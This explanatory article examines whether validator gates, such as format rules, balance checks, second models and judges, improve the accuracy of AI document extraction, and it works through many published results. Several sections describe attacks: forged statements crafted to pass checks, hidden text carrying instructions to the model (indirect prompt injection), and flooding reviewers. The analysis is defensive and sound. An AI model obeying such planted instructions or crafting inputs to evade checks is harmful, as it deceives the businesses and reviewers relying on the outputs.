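# Do validator gates improve accuracy when inputs are attacked? Selective answering, human review and checks built for accidental errors

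## What is a validator gate, and what does it mean for one to improve accuracy?

A validator gate is a rule that sends values an AI system has extracted from documents straight into use if they pass a set of automatic checks, and to a person if they don't. The finance industry calls the unreviewed route straight-through processing. Banks, insurers and accounts departments have reason to want a gate because current models read an invoice or a bank statement correctly most of the time, which makes checking every field by hand mostly wasted effort. But some checking is still needed, since a single misread amount can send money to the wrong place.

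In a system with a validator gate, the extractor is the model that reads an input and proposes a value, a record or a decision. A validator is an automatic check on that proposal, such as a format rule, a checksum, a sum that must balance, or a second model. The gate releases outputs that pass the validators and sends the others to human review. These checks suit accidental errors, such as a smudged digit or a dropped minus sign. Whether they still help when somebody has made the document to get a wrong value accepted is a separate question.

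### One bank statement

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, follows a fictitious bank statement through all of these parts. The account opens with 2,450,000 rupees, and three transactions bring it to 2,610,250. A payroll batch of 480,000 on 28 October then leaves a closing balance of 2,130,250. The extractor reads every digit of the payroll line correctly but drops the minus sign, so it reports a positive 480,000. A character-based score would be nearly perfect, even though the outgoing payment is now recorded as incoming money.

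The validator checks that each running balance equals the one before it, plus credits, minus debits, plus any adjustments. With payroll counted as a credit, the sum comes to 3,090,250, which is 960,000 more than the page shows, or twice the payroll, so the check fails. The software logs the failure of a critical field, attaches the image of the line and its column, and queues the record for a person to review. The reviewer can confirm the transcription, correct the signed value or mark the source as ambiguous, and must give a reason code. Nothing reaches the ledger until the reviewer has done this.

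Lonkar uses the trace only to illustrate control logic. The paper reports no new model, dataset or measured result, so it doesn't show how often a real extractor drops a sign or a real reviewer notices. The arithmetic does show that a running balance can catch a mistake that breaks a relation between numbers on the page. If the extractor had instead misread the date of the payroll batch, the balance would have held and the record would have gone through.

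Some gates sort inputs into more than two groups, although two are enough for counting purposes. *FinixDoc* (2026) describes a pipeline for labelling financial documents that sorts pages into auto-accept, spot-check and must-review. People audit only a sample of the spot-check pages.

### Five numbers from one table

In this invented example, an extractor produces 1,000 outputs and the gate sends some of them to reviewers. The reviewers miss 8 of the 80 errors they receive and wrongly change 2 of the 45 correct values.

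| | Extractor correct | Extractor wrong | All | Still wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the gate | 855 | 20 | 875 | 20 |
| Sent to review | 45 | 80 | 125 | 10 |
| All outputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 30 |

Coverage is the share of all outputs that the gate releases, here 875 of 1,000, or 87.5%. Raw accuracy (a) is the share of all outputs that are correct before any filtering, here 90%. Accepted accuracy is the share of released outputs that are correct, 855 of 875, or 97.7%. Selective risk is one minus accepted accuracy, the 20 wrong outputs among the 875, or 2.3%. The error of the whole system after review is the share of all outputs that end up wrong, whether released by the gate or sent to review, which is 30 of 1,000, or 3.0%.

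The validators pass correct outputs with probability s, here 855/900 = 0.95, and wrong outputs with probability m, here 20/100 = 0.20. The gate raises accepted accuracy only because s is higher than m. If m were higher, the gate would lower accuracy.

In the simplest sense, a gate improves accuracy when accepted accuracy exceeds raw accuracy, as 97.7% exceeds 90%. A gate can easily achieve this by releasing very few outputs, so Lonkar calls selective accuracy meaningless unless coverage is reported with it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) covers another measure, which compares the error rate among rejected outputs with the error rate among all outputs. In the table, these rates are 64% and 10%, so the validators are picking out errors rather than rejecting outputs indiscriminately.

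Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, express the whole-system figure as the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's loss on the cases it hands over, where the human's loss can include the cost of asking. This figure measures the result a business ends up with, but it doesn't separate the validators' contribution from the reviewers'. If a gate picked 125 outputs at random for review, accuracy on the accepted outputs would stay at about 90%, but the final error would still fall a little because reviewers would correct some of the errors in the outputs they received.

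### The reject option

The idea predates modern AI and began with reading print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) applied statistical decision theory to recognising characters corrupted by worn type and device noise. The machine had one channel for each character and another for rejection. The designer either weighted the consequences of each decision and minimised the expected loss, or fixed a rejection rate and minimised the errors at that rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

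Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a rejection a penalty of c, and a correct answer none. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should answer when p is above 1 − c and otherwise reject. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the machine should answer whenever p is above 0.8, whether its true value is 0.88 or 0.96.

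Lonkar derives a version for document review. If a value is correct with probability q, an error loses L, a review costs c, and a reviewed value stays wrong with probability r, then review pays when

q < 1 − r − c/L.

This is Chow's rule when the reviewer is perfect and L is 1. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 2. A perfect reviewer should then see every value whose probability of being correct is below 0.98. If the reviewer leaves 5% of values wrong, the threshold drops to 0.93.

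El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supplied the definitions that most later work uses. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), in which f gives the answer for an input x and g(x) is the probability of releasing it. Coverage is the average of g over the inputs, Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)], and risk is the average loss on the accepted ones:

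R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g).

Here Y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the table gives 0.020/0.875, the same 2.3% as before. El-Yaniv and Wiener called the exchange of one quantity for the other the risk-coverage trade-off, and the name is still used. NIST, the US standards institute, scored a test of digit-recognition systems similarly, by plotting error rate against rejection rate.

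Coverage and selective risk are both averages over a population of inputs, so they depend on the documents a gate receives as well as on the gate itself. If different people start sending documents, both numbers can change even if the software doesn't. Chow assumed that the designer had adequate statistics on the style of the characters and the noise. That is reasonable for worn type, because the damage doesn't depend on where the rejection threshold is set. El-Yaniv and Wiener allow for an adversary who knows the learning algorithm and picks the worst population for it, but the learner then trains on a sample from that same population, and the adversary cannot change the population once the gate is in use.

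### Checks and confidence scores

Most gates in this literature use confidence, a number that the model generates or that is computed from its internal workings, and release any answer that scores above a threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues call this kind of gate a dependent rejector, because it works from the predictor's output, and contrast it with a separated rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the predictor. A validator also works from the output, but it uses evidence other than the predictor's confidence. For example, whether the running balance adds up doesn't depend on how confident the extractor was about the payroll line.

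This matters because an extractor's own signals are poor at separating correct fields from wrong ones. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two models that read page images, using real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. They measured each signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (chance is 0.5). Stated confidence and agreement across five repeated readings both scored between 0.54 and 0.74. Repetition did not help, which Jin and colleagues attribute to systematic errors, where the model returns the same wrong value every time. A checksum catches these errors as readily as random ones.

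Confidence scores have some advantages over pass-or-fail checks. They exist for every field, including those that no arithmetic check covers, such as a payee's name. An operator can also raise the confidence threshold to trade coverage for accuracy in small steps, whereas a fixed set of checks gives a single point on the risk-coverage curve until somebody adds, drops or loosens a check. But raising the threshold can lower accuracy if the score ranks outputs poorly. Doku (2026) proved in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of accepted outputs if and only if no band of scores is more accurate, on average, than everything above it.

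Builders can combine the two. Jin and colleagues use eight validation features, along with features for legibility and layout, to estimate a single probability, and their gate applies a threshold to it. The validation features include valid dates and currency codes, bank-account checksums, whether net plus tax equals gross, and agreement with a second model. In a design like this, a failed sum lowers the probability, but other evidence can, at least in principle, outweigh it. Lonkar's design sends every failed arithmetic check to review or quarantine, regardless of other evidence. A vendor could fairly describe either design as "using validation", so it helps to ask which one they mean.

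### True to the page, true to the facts

So far, "correct" has meant either that an output matches the page or that it matches the facts the page is supposed to record. A faithful output matches what the input says, whether or not the input is true.

When a document is honest, an answer almost always meets both standards or neither, unless the document contains a misprint. Lonkar points out that a failed arithmetic check may reflect an inconsistency in the source rather than an extraction error. Lonkar also rules out silent repairs of uncertain text, since a model that corrected a misprint this way would get the fact right but misreport what the page says.

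An output can be entirely faithful to a forged document and still be false. In an invented variation on Lonkar's statement, the account holder is applying for a loan and changes the payroll line to 180,000 and the closing balance to 2,430,250. The extractor reads both figures correctly. The running-balance check passes, because 2,610,250 minus 180,000 is 2,430,250. The gate releases the output, which overstates the applicant's cash by 300,000 rupees.

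Checks that use only the document itself cannot detect this. *MADP* (2026) describes an invoice pipeline whose consistency checks use a document's internal relations "to verify data correctness without external references", and which raises confidence to near certainty when they pass. That is sensible for reading errors, but if the invoice's author made the numbers agree, passing the checks doesn't show that the numbers are true.

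Published accuracy figures have the same ambiguity. Where annotators label page images, the reference answer is what the page shows, so a score against it measures faithfulness to the page. If ten of the 855 correct releases in the table were faithful readings of forged pages, accepted accuracy would be 97.7% measured against the pages and 96.6% measured against the facts. A benchmark labelled from the images would give the first figure, but a lender or payer needs the second. Lonkar states that a benchmark score does not certify fraud detection.

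### What an attacker controls, and wants

An attacked input is one that someone has altered or fabricated to get a wrong output released or a correct one withheld. The attack share (π) is the fraction of inputs that are attacked. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, and these categories apply to documents with little difficulty.

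Attackers with no access to a model can still change its output if they control text it reads. In tests on local copies of public forecasting systems, *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) found that publishing news articles could move a language model's probability forecasts by 0.1 to 0.3, and that a handful of articles flipped most of the forecasts. Those systems forecast events rather than extract fields from documents, but the attacker's access is similar.

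Anyone who submits a scan or a PDF also controls the image, including the typeface and the sharpness of each digit. They may also control content that human readers don't see, such as white text on a white background or a text layer that differs from the visible page. Hidden text can contain a false value or instructions for the model. Such instructions are a form of indirect prompt injection, which the OECD's summary of the NIST taxonomy lists among the attacks on generative AI. Hidden content works by making the extractor's output differ from the visible page, so a person who compares the two can notice the difference. That comparison doesn't expose a well-made forgery, because the false value appears on the page itself.

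An adaptive attacker knows the validators and designs the input to pass them. Anyone can get some of that knowledge, because the running-balance equation is ordinary bookkeeping and the checksum rule for international bank account numbers is public.

Vassilev's slides on the NIST taxonomy distinguish integrity violations, which cause incorrect model output, from availability breakdowns, which disrupt timely and reliable access to a model. An attacker who aims to get a wrong value released is attempting an integrity violation, if the term also covers outputs that are wrong only when judged against the facts. Getting a correct value withheld is closer to an availability breakdown. A debtor might want a valid claim delayed, or a fraudster might want the reviewers kept busy. This aim is easy to overlook because it need not add any errors to the released outputs. If an attacker pushed 100 of the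 table's 855 correct releases into review, the same 20 wrong values would be released, but coverage would fall from 87.5% to 77.5%, selective risk would rise from 2.3% to 2.6%, and the reviewers would have 225 records to check instead of 125.

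## How much do validator gates help when errors are accidental?

On honest documents, a gate works well when the extractor's mistakes cause outputs to fail the validators' checks. Five kinds of validator are in common use, each testing something different. For several of them, published results are detailed enough to estimate m, the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the estimates range from under a tenth to more than nine-tenths.

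### Schema and format rules

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the type of each, and may restrict a field to a fixed list of values. Checking an output against the schema catches a missing total, a date in a thirteenth month or a currency code that doesn't exist. It can't catch a wrong value in the right format, such as a different date from the same page.

Current models rarely break format rules. Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, extracted 3,896 working rules from 115 corporate guideline documents, and 99.1% of them passed the format checks. A check that almost everything passes can't raise accuracy by much. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, compared six ways of connecting a language model to business software, on tasks that included extracting fields from synthetic invoices. Three of the six produced outputs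 that nearly always fitted the schema, but their average quality scores were between 0.91 and 0.94. The scoring program flagged schema-valid outputs most often on two tasks, one of which was extraction.

Format rules also tend to work best on the fields where the model is already most accurate. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) covers a language model that extracted data from endometriosis ultrasound reports. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, and most of its mistakes in those fields were mechanical errors that a rule could detect. Accuracy fell to 77.3% on fields where it had to choose a category and 80.0% on free text, and the mistakes there were well-formed, so a format rule would miss them.

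A strict format check can also reject correct answers. Kotte (2026), in *PromptPort*, tested six models on pulling camera settings out of 37,346 short descriptions of photographs. Many answers contained the right values but wrapped them in formatting marks or a sentence of explanation, which a strict parser rejects. Repairing the format first raised one model's F1 score from 0.421 to 0.588, although the model had extracted nothing new. (F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of the wanted values that the model found.)

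A schema constrains only what its designer declared. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) had a model turn short texts into graphs of statements that support or attack one another. Where the schema gave a closed list of permitted values, the model always used a value from the list. But the schema left the type of argument as free text, with an informal instruction to follow a standard list, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained a type that isn't on that list.

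### Values that appear on the page

Another check searches for each extracted value in the text that character-recognition software finds on the page. It catches invented values and some misreadings, but not values that appear on the page and were put in the wrong field. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a model gave 08/06/2020 as the issue date of a broadcast confirmation, with a stated confidence of 99.5%. That was the printing date, from the page's footer. The issue date was 07/21/2020.

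This kind of mistake seems to be common. Jin and colleagues counted a field as correct only if it matched the reference answer after both were put in a standard format. By that measure, their two models got between 52% and 64% of fields right, depending on the dataset, although between 85% and 98% of the extracted values were on the page. At least about a third of all fields therefore held a value that was on the page but wrong. A gate that checked only whether a value was on the page would have passed at least 70% of the wrong values on real invoices and at least 94% on advertising order forms.

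The check also rejects a correct value when the recognition software misreads a character that the extractor read properly.

### Sums that must balance

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, measured the effect of adding an arithmetic check to these two checks. They ran two models on receipts from two public collections, CORD and SROIE, and discarded every document that failed a check. The arithmetic check used a schema of 53 fields linked by equations. For example, line items must add up to the subtotal, and net total plus tax must equal the gross total, with a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding.

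The table gives the F1 score, out of 100, for the documents that remained after each level, with the share remaining in brackets. Neither model had been trained on these receipts.

| Checks applied | CORD, Ministral-8B | CORD, Pixtral-12B | SROIE, Ministral-8B | SROIE, Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 (100%) | 69.0 (100%) | 39.4 (100%) | 40.5 (100%) |
| Format | 60.0 (100%) | 69.0 (100%) | 39.6 (99.1%) | 40.5 (100%) |
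| Format and text | 65.0 (76%) | 70.3 (83%) | 48.1 (41%) | 42.9 (55.7%) |
| Format, text and arithmetic | 69.3 (25%) | 74.0 (44%) | 52.7 (11.7%) | 45.4 (19.9%) |

The format check made almost no difference. The text check and the arithmetic check each raised the score in every column, but together they removed more than half of the documents. The remaining documents satisfied every equation that the software could test, but in three of the four columns none of them had every field correct, and in the fourth only 4.5% did.

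Part of the reason is how the software treats missing values. It computes what it can from the values it has and skips any equation that still has a gap. If a model extracts only the line items, the software computes the total from them, so the total automatically agrees with the items. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the more fields a model tries to extract, the more likely it is to fail the check. So a gate like this favours incomplete outputs unless it also requires the fields that matter to the business.

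Retrying until a version passes has a similar effect. When Pixtral-12B read each CORD receipt 16 times instead of once, the share of receipts with at least one passing version rose from 44% to 83%, but the F1 score of the kept versions fell from 74.0 to 71.5. On SROIE, the share rose from 20% to 51% and the score fell from 45.4 to 41.9. Hemmer and colleagues rightly present retrying as a way to keep more documents, but each retry is also another chance for a wrong reading to pass.

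Correct readings can also fail the arithmetic checks. After Hemmer and colleagues corrected the reference labels by hand, 3.5% of the CORD receipts and 4.5% of the SROIE receipts still broke a rule. The most common cause was number formats that swap commas and full stops. Other causes were discounts that the schema couldn't represent, cropped or faded print, and, on a few receipts, the shop's own arithmetic errors.

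### Agreement between readings and between models

Repeated readings expose errors that vary between attempts, but not systematic errors, which weakened agreement as a signal in Jin and colleagues' tests. A gate that relied on agreement among their five readings and allowed errors in up to 10% of the fields it released would have released less than 0.5% of all fields.

A second model is more useful, because its mistakes are partly different. In the broadcast example, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose the footer date and Qwen3.6-27B chose the right one. But checking whether the models agree can't catch a mistake they both make, and a confusing page could well mislead both.

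### Many checks in one score

The gate that Jin and colleagues propose uses a single reading instead of the five and adds 26 measurements to the eight validation features. Eleven concern legibility, such as the sharpness of the print and whether the recognition software's output matches the model's. The other fifteen concern position, mainly how far the value lies from where that field appeared on similar pages. A decision-tree model, trained on fields with known answers, combines the features and measurements. It gave the footer date a probability of 0.083 and the true issue date 0.943.

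When the two extractors disagree, the system keeps whichever value scores higher, and the gate then applies a threshold chosen on separate documents. The test covered 500 real invoices from DocILE, 200 synthetic invoices from FATURA and 200 advertising order forms from VRDU. With the error rate among released fields held to 10% or less, the gate released 49% of fields on the real invoices, 72% on the synthetic ones and 71% on the order forms. Gating on the models' stated confidence would have released between 0.1% and 7%.

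This is a large improvement on extractors that were right 52% to 64% of the time, but the rules contributed little to it. When Jin and colleagues measured how much each group of features influenced the score, position accounted for 49%, legibility for 39%, and validation, including agreement with the second model, for the remaining 12%. They say the rules added little because the errors were well-formed and none of the documents had identifiers with checksums. They expect rules to help more on trade orders, which do have such identifiers.

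A 10% error rate is also high for payments, where Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved amount a critical error. With a 5% error limit, the gate released only 28% of fields on the real invoices and left the rest to people.

### A language model as judge

A judge can assess qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an instruction is ambiguous. In Sedigin and colleagues' system, a language model scores each extracted rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the gate releases the rule only if every score is at least 4. The gate released 71.4% of the extracted rules. Experts who hadn't seen the scores then labelled 300 rules and accepted 94.1% of those the judge had approved. This and the other agreement figures imply that the judge approved about 14 of the roughly 70 rules the experts rejected, so m was about 20%.

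Sedigin and colleagues also report that their whole pipeline reduced "hallucination" from 15.7% to 3.2%. They measure hallucination by how closely a rule's wording resembles the nearest sentence in the source. A rule that drops the word "not" could still score well, so the expert labels are better evidence.

When an exact rule can identify a defect, an ordinary program checks for it better than a language model judge. Bąba and Chudziak planted structural defects in their graphs, such as duplicate identifiers and circular support, and a language model found at least 96% of each type. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 defect-free graphs, and on 6.2% of those 112 its verdict changed between identical requests. A program written to test for these defects found all of them with no false positives, and took about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for the model.

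A verifier also needs access to the source. Kotte trained a small language model as a verifier to estimate whether each camera setting was right, and used its estimates to choose among the six extractors' answers. The F1 score was 0.890 when the verifier was given the original description along with the answer, and 0.695 when it was given only the answer.

### What still gets through

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. Before a query runs, the checks look for unknown tables, retired columns and forbidden joins. Afterwards, they test whether the query applied the required filters and dates, and whether the result is empty or impossible. On Lee's development questions, 14 of the 86 answers that passed the checks were wrong. On a separate validation set, 8 of the 24 that passed were wrong, but 24 answers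 are too few to establish that the true error rate was higher there.

The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. Lee had already fixed a rule that wrongly rejected correct queries from two families of questions. With only 140 queries tested, the true rate of wrongly rejecting correct queries could still be about 2%.

Both sets of checks get their definitions of business terms from the same file, so a wrong definition there passes both. In the final test the agent returned 37 answers, of which 13 were wrong. All 13 were replies to questions that it should have declined or asked the user to clarify. The other 24 questions did have an answer, and the agent got them all right. Lee didn't run the agent with the checks switched off, so the results don't show how many errors the checks removed.

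Lee tried to find the remaining errors by scoring the answers that had passed. The first scoring method was built from the agent's own record of each query. It gave most of the answers the same score because they had all satisfied the same checks. A statistical model fitted to replace it was worse at ranking the test answers.

In Liu and Chen's *VERA-8B* (2026), a model reads company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and either flags audit risks, quoting evidence for each, or reports that it found no adequate evidence. The gate releases a decision if the model's confidence is clear-cut and the output passes an evidence check. It released decisions automatically for 258 of 310 test filings (83.2%), and 5 of those decisions were wrong, a selective risk of 1.94%.

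That figure looks less impressive next to the model's 97.1% accuracy with no gate, or 9 errors in 310. Six of the errors were false alarms and three were missed risks, according to Liu and Chen's other figures. The gate sent all three missed risks to reviewers, and catching those is probably more valuable than catching false alarms. But it released five of the six false alarms, each with a quotation that the evidence check had accepted. The reviewers received 52 filings, and the model had been wrong on 4 of them.

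Liu and Chen had decided in advance to certify the gate only if a statistical bound on false admissions was low enough. The bound was too high, so they issued no certificate. This can happen even when the observed error is low, because the bound is the highest error rate that the sample can't rule out, and small samples rule out little. If the gate released 82 of the 99 calibration filings, about the same share as in the test, and every one was right, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. With two errors among the 82, it could be 7.5%. Even the 5 errors in 258 on the test set are compatible with a true rate of 4%. (These bounds are illustrative calculations, not Liu and Chen's own.) Samples of this size may therefore be too small to show that a gate's true error rate is below 2%, even when it is.

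The next table compares five gates whose published figures allow an estimate of m. The rows for Hemmer and colleagues use a version of Ministral-8B that they trained on labelled receipts. The row for Jin and colleagues uses Qwen3.6-27B alone, with the 10% error limit.

| Gate | Unit | Coverage | Raw accuracy | Accepted accuracy | Wrong outputs that pass (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemmer and colleagues, CORD | whole receipt | 85% | 74% | 83.5% | 54% |
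| Hemmer and colleagues, SROIE | whole receipt | 46% | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Jin and colleagues, DocILE | field | 39% | 52% | 90% or more | 8% or less |
| Sedigin and colleagues, expert sample | extracted rule | about 79% | about 77% | 94% | about 20% |
| Liu and Chen | filing | 83% | 97% | 98% | 56% |

Accepted accuracy is higher than raw accuracy in every row, so these gates help when inputs aren't attacked. The gain varies widely, and the rows aren't strictly comparable because getting a whole receipt right is much harder than getting one field right. In three of the five rows, around half of the wrong outputs passed the gate. The gate that stopped the most errors also released the smallest share of outputs.

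### Where these errors came from

The values of m in the table are averages over mistakes that models made by accident. A model that misreads a total doesn't also change the line items to match, so adding up the line items can expose the mistake. These experiments don't test errors that somebody has chosen to get past the checks.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption that future documents will resemble past ones. Jin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for a bank, where the same forms and counterparties recur. In their design, an unfamiliar layout lowers a document's score. After review, the document is added to the index of past pages, so a new template becomes familiar after a few appearances.

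The reference answer for a filing is also positive only if the filing itself contains evidence of a risk. Some of the filings in Liu and Chen's data came from companies that the regulator later took action against. If a company committed fraud but its filing showed no sign of it, "no adequate evidence" counts as the correct answer, and that filing could be among the 182 automatic negatives that Liu and Chen report as 100% right.

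## When are accepted outputs less accurate than unfiltered ones?

All five gates in the last table raised accuracy. A gate does this when the pass rate of correct outputs (s) is higher than the pass rate of wrong outputs (m). An attacker can reverse this order. Mixing honest and attacked inputs can also reverse it, even when the gate raises accuracy on each kind separately.

### The condition

Suppose a share a of all outputs is correct. A share s of these pass, so correct releases make up as of all outputs. The other 1 − a are wrong and a share m of them pass, so wrong releases make up (1 − a)m. Coverage is the sum of the two, and accepted accuracy is the correct part divided by that sum:

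accepted accuracy = as / (as + (1 − a)m).

This is larger than a only if s is larger than the denominator. The denominator is an average of s and m, weighted by a and 1 − a, and s can exceed an average of itself and m only by exceeding m. So the gate raises accuracy if s is greater than m, changes nothing if they are equal, and lowers accuracy if s is smaller. (If every output is right, or every output is wrong, no gate can change the accuracy.)

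The same result is easier to use as a ratio. The gate multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by s/m. In the first section's table of 1,000 outputs, that ratio was 900 to 100, or 9, before the gate. Since s/m was 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, the ratio after the gate was 9 × 4.75 = 42.75, which matches the 855 correct and 20 wrong outputs released.

High accuracy on accepted outputs can therefore come from a good extractor as well as from a good gate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that language models trained to decline questions owed their apparent advantage largely to better answers, and much less to better choices about which questions to decline.

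An equivalent formula uses covariance. Let R be 1 when the gate releases an output and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 when the output is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

accepted accuracy − raw accuracy = Cov(R, Y) / coverage = a(1 − a)(s − m) / coverage.

The covariance is the share of outputs that are both released and correct, minus what that share would be if release and correctness were unrelated. In the first section's table, this is 0.855 − 0.9 × 0.875, or 0.0675. Dividing by the coverage of 0.875 gives 0.077, the rise in accuracy from 90% to 97.7%.

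Survey statisticians know this identity in another form, because people who answer a survey are a selection from a population just as released outputs are. *Big data, big problems* (2021) sets out the version that Meng published in 2018, in which the error of a sample average is

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, f is the share of the population sampled (for a gate, its coverage), and σ is the quantity's standard deviation. The middle factor is 0.38 at 87.5% coverage, 1 at 50% and 3 at 10%, so for a given correlation, a strict gate changes accuracy more than a lax one. The sign of the correlation determines whether accuracy rises or falls. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, the identity holds however the sample was selected. It doesn't assume that inputs are honest or resemble past ones.

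When accepted outputs are less accurate than unfiltered ones, the gate does worse than sending the same number of outputs to review at random. It doesn't let more wrong values through, because a gate can only withhold outputs. *Theoria* (2026), which describes a system for checking informal reasoning, applies a similar standard, under which verification contributes nothing if certified and declined answers are right about equally often.

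### Reversals without an attacker

A badly chosen signal can fail this test on ordinary inputs. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), language models marked each of their answers to keep or withdraw. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18.1% of its answers, and only 25.3% of those were right, compared with 98.6% of the answers it withdrew. These figures imply that s was about 0.05 and m about 0.92. A gate that relied on the marks would have cut accuracy from about 85% to 25%. The reversal is so complete that the model may have confused the two labels, and a gate that released the "withdrawn" answers instead would have raised accuracy to 98.6%. But an operator could discover the reversal only by checking some answers from both groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks were useless, since the answers it kept and those it withdrew were both about 94% correct.

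Most confidence signals do better than this, some only slightly. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four models answered questions and then could abstain. In all seven combinations of model and question set, s (the share of correct answers released) was higher than m (the share of wrong answers released). On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o's abstentions imply an s of 0.35 and an m of 0.15, enough to raise accuracy from 64% to 80% while releasing 28% of answers. For Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.86 and 0.83, which would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a more useful signal. Withholding the least confident 10% of results raised accuracy in all 36 settings tested, by an average of 4.8 points.

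Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, measured a filter that lowered accuracy. A model answered each question about an image four times, a second model scored the answers, and the highest and lowest scorers formed a pair for training. The higher-scored answer was right in 52% of pairs. This fell to 47% when Lin kept only pairs with a wide gap between the scores, but rose to as much as 87% when Lin kept pairs whose top score was high. A wide gap can arise because the worst answer is terrible, so it is weak evidence that the best one is right. The result comes from one pairing of models and concerns training data, but the drop in accuracy is the same as for a gate with s about 18% lower than m.

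A pre-registered experiment on security software seems at first to show that fixed rules do similar harm. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) studied an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities in web applications. Before the agent's findings go into its report, they are reviewed by a second model, which judges the evidence, and by fixed rules, which apply the verdicts and limit how severe a finding can be. Moutesidis tested the agent with both parts, with each part alone and with neither, running each arrangement five times on each of two practice applications, for 40 runs in total. On one application, nearly all findings were true in every arrangement. On the other, the median share of reported findings that were true was as follows:

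| | No verifier model | Verifier model |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptance rules | 0.400 | 0.444 |
| Acceptance rules | 0.312 | 0.500 |

The rules-only arrangement had a median accuracy of 0.312, compared with 0.400 when there was no acceptance stage. The rules accepted every finding in those runs, true or false (s = m = 1), so accepted accuracy equaled raw accuracy, and the gap must reflect differences in what the agent proposed. Each median comes from five runs, and Moutesidis declined to test the gap after seeing it.

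The planned test checked whether the effect of the rules depended on the verifier being present. It found no evidence that it did (p = 0.72), but with five runs per arrangement it could easily have missed such an effect. The true and false labels are also provisional, because they came from a model in the same family as the agent and the human check that Moutesidis had registered had not yet been done. The experiment therefore can't establish that acceptance rules make reports less accurate.

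In the arrangement with neither part, accepted findings were very slightly less accurate than unfiltered ones. A basic filter that runs whenever the agent records a finding passed 96.2% of the true findings and 98.3% of the false ones. It removed only four findings, so this could be chance. The verifier model on its own was more selective, passing 98.9% of true findings and 82.5% of false ones. In an earlier 20-run comparison, removing the whole acceptance stage lowered the median share of true findings from 0.471 to 0.353.

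Even a gate that satisfies the condition can release many errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of language models about 22,000 factual questions. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. Their reported counts for Qwen3-8B show the effect of a gate that releases answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.95. In the base version, m was 0.4% and accepted accuracy was 97%. In the instruction-following version, m was 12.8% and accepted accuracy was 74%. That was still well above the instruction-following version's raw accuracy of 38%, because s was also higher, at 61% compared with 18% in the base version. The gate improved accuracy in both versions, but it released 50 wrong answers from the base version and 1,768 from the instruction-following one.

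### A gate that fails only on attacked inputs

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, m rose because the model changed. It can also rise because the inputs change, since an attacker will try to produce wrong values that pass. In an invented example, 800 honest and 200 attacked inputs go through the same gate, and "correct" means true to the facts. On honest inputs, a is 0.95, s is 0.90 and m is 0.30. On attacked inputs, a is 0.40, s is 0.70 and m is 0.90. The lower s allows for true values that the extractor reports but that clash with the altered figures around them.

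| | Honest | Attacked | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the gate | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| Released and correct | 684 | 56 | 740 |
| Released and wrong | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Raw accuracy | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Accepted accuracy | 98% | 34% | 86% |

Accuracy falls by six points on attacked inputs but rises by two points overall, so the gate would look beneficial in a test on the whole batch. Attacks account for 108 of the 120 released errors, or 90%. The gate stops 28 of the 40 accidental errors but only 12 of the 120 wrong values from attacks. It also sends reviewers 100 correct outputs, so most of what they receive is already right.

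Changing only the attack share (π) gives these results.

| Attack share | Raw accuracy | Accepted accuracy | Released errors due to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 94.5% | 97.7% | 27% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 95.2% | 65% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 90% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 67.2% | 97% |

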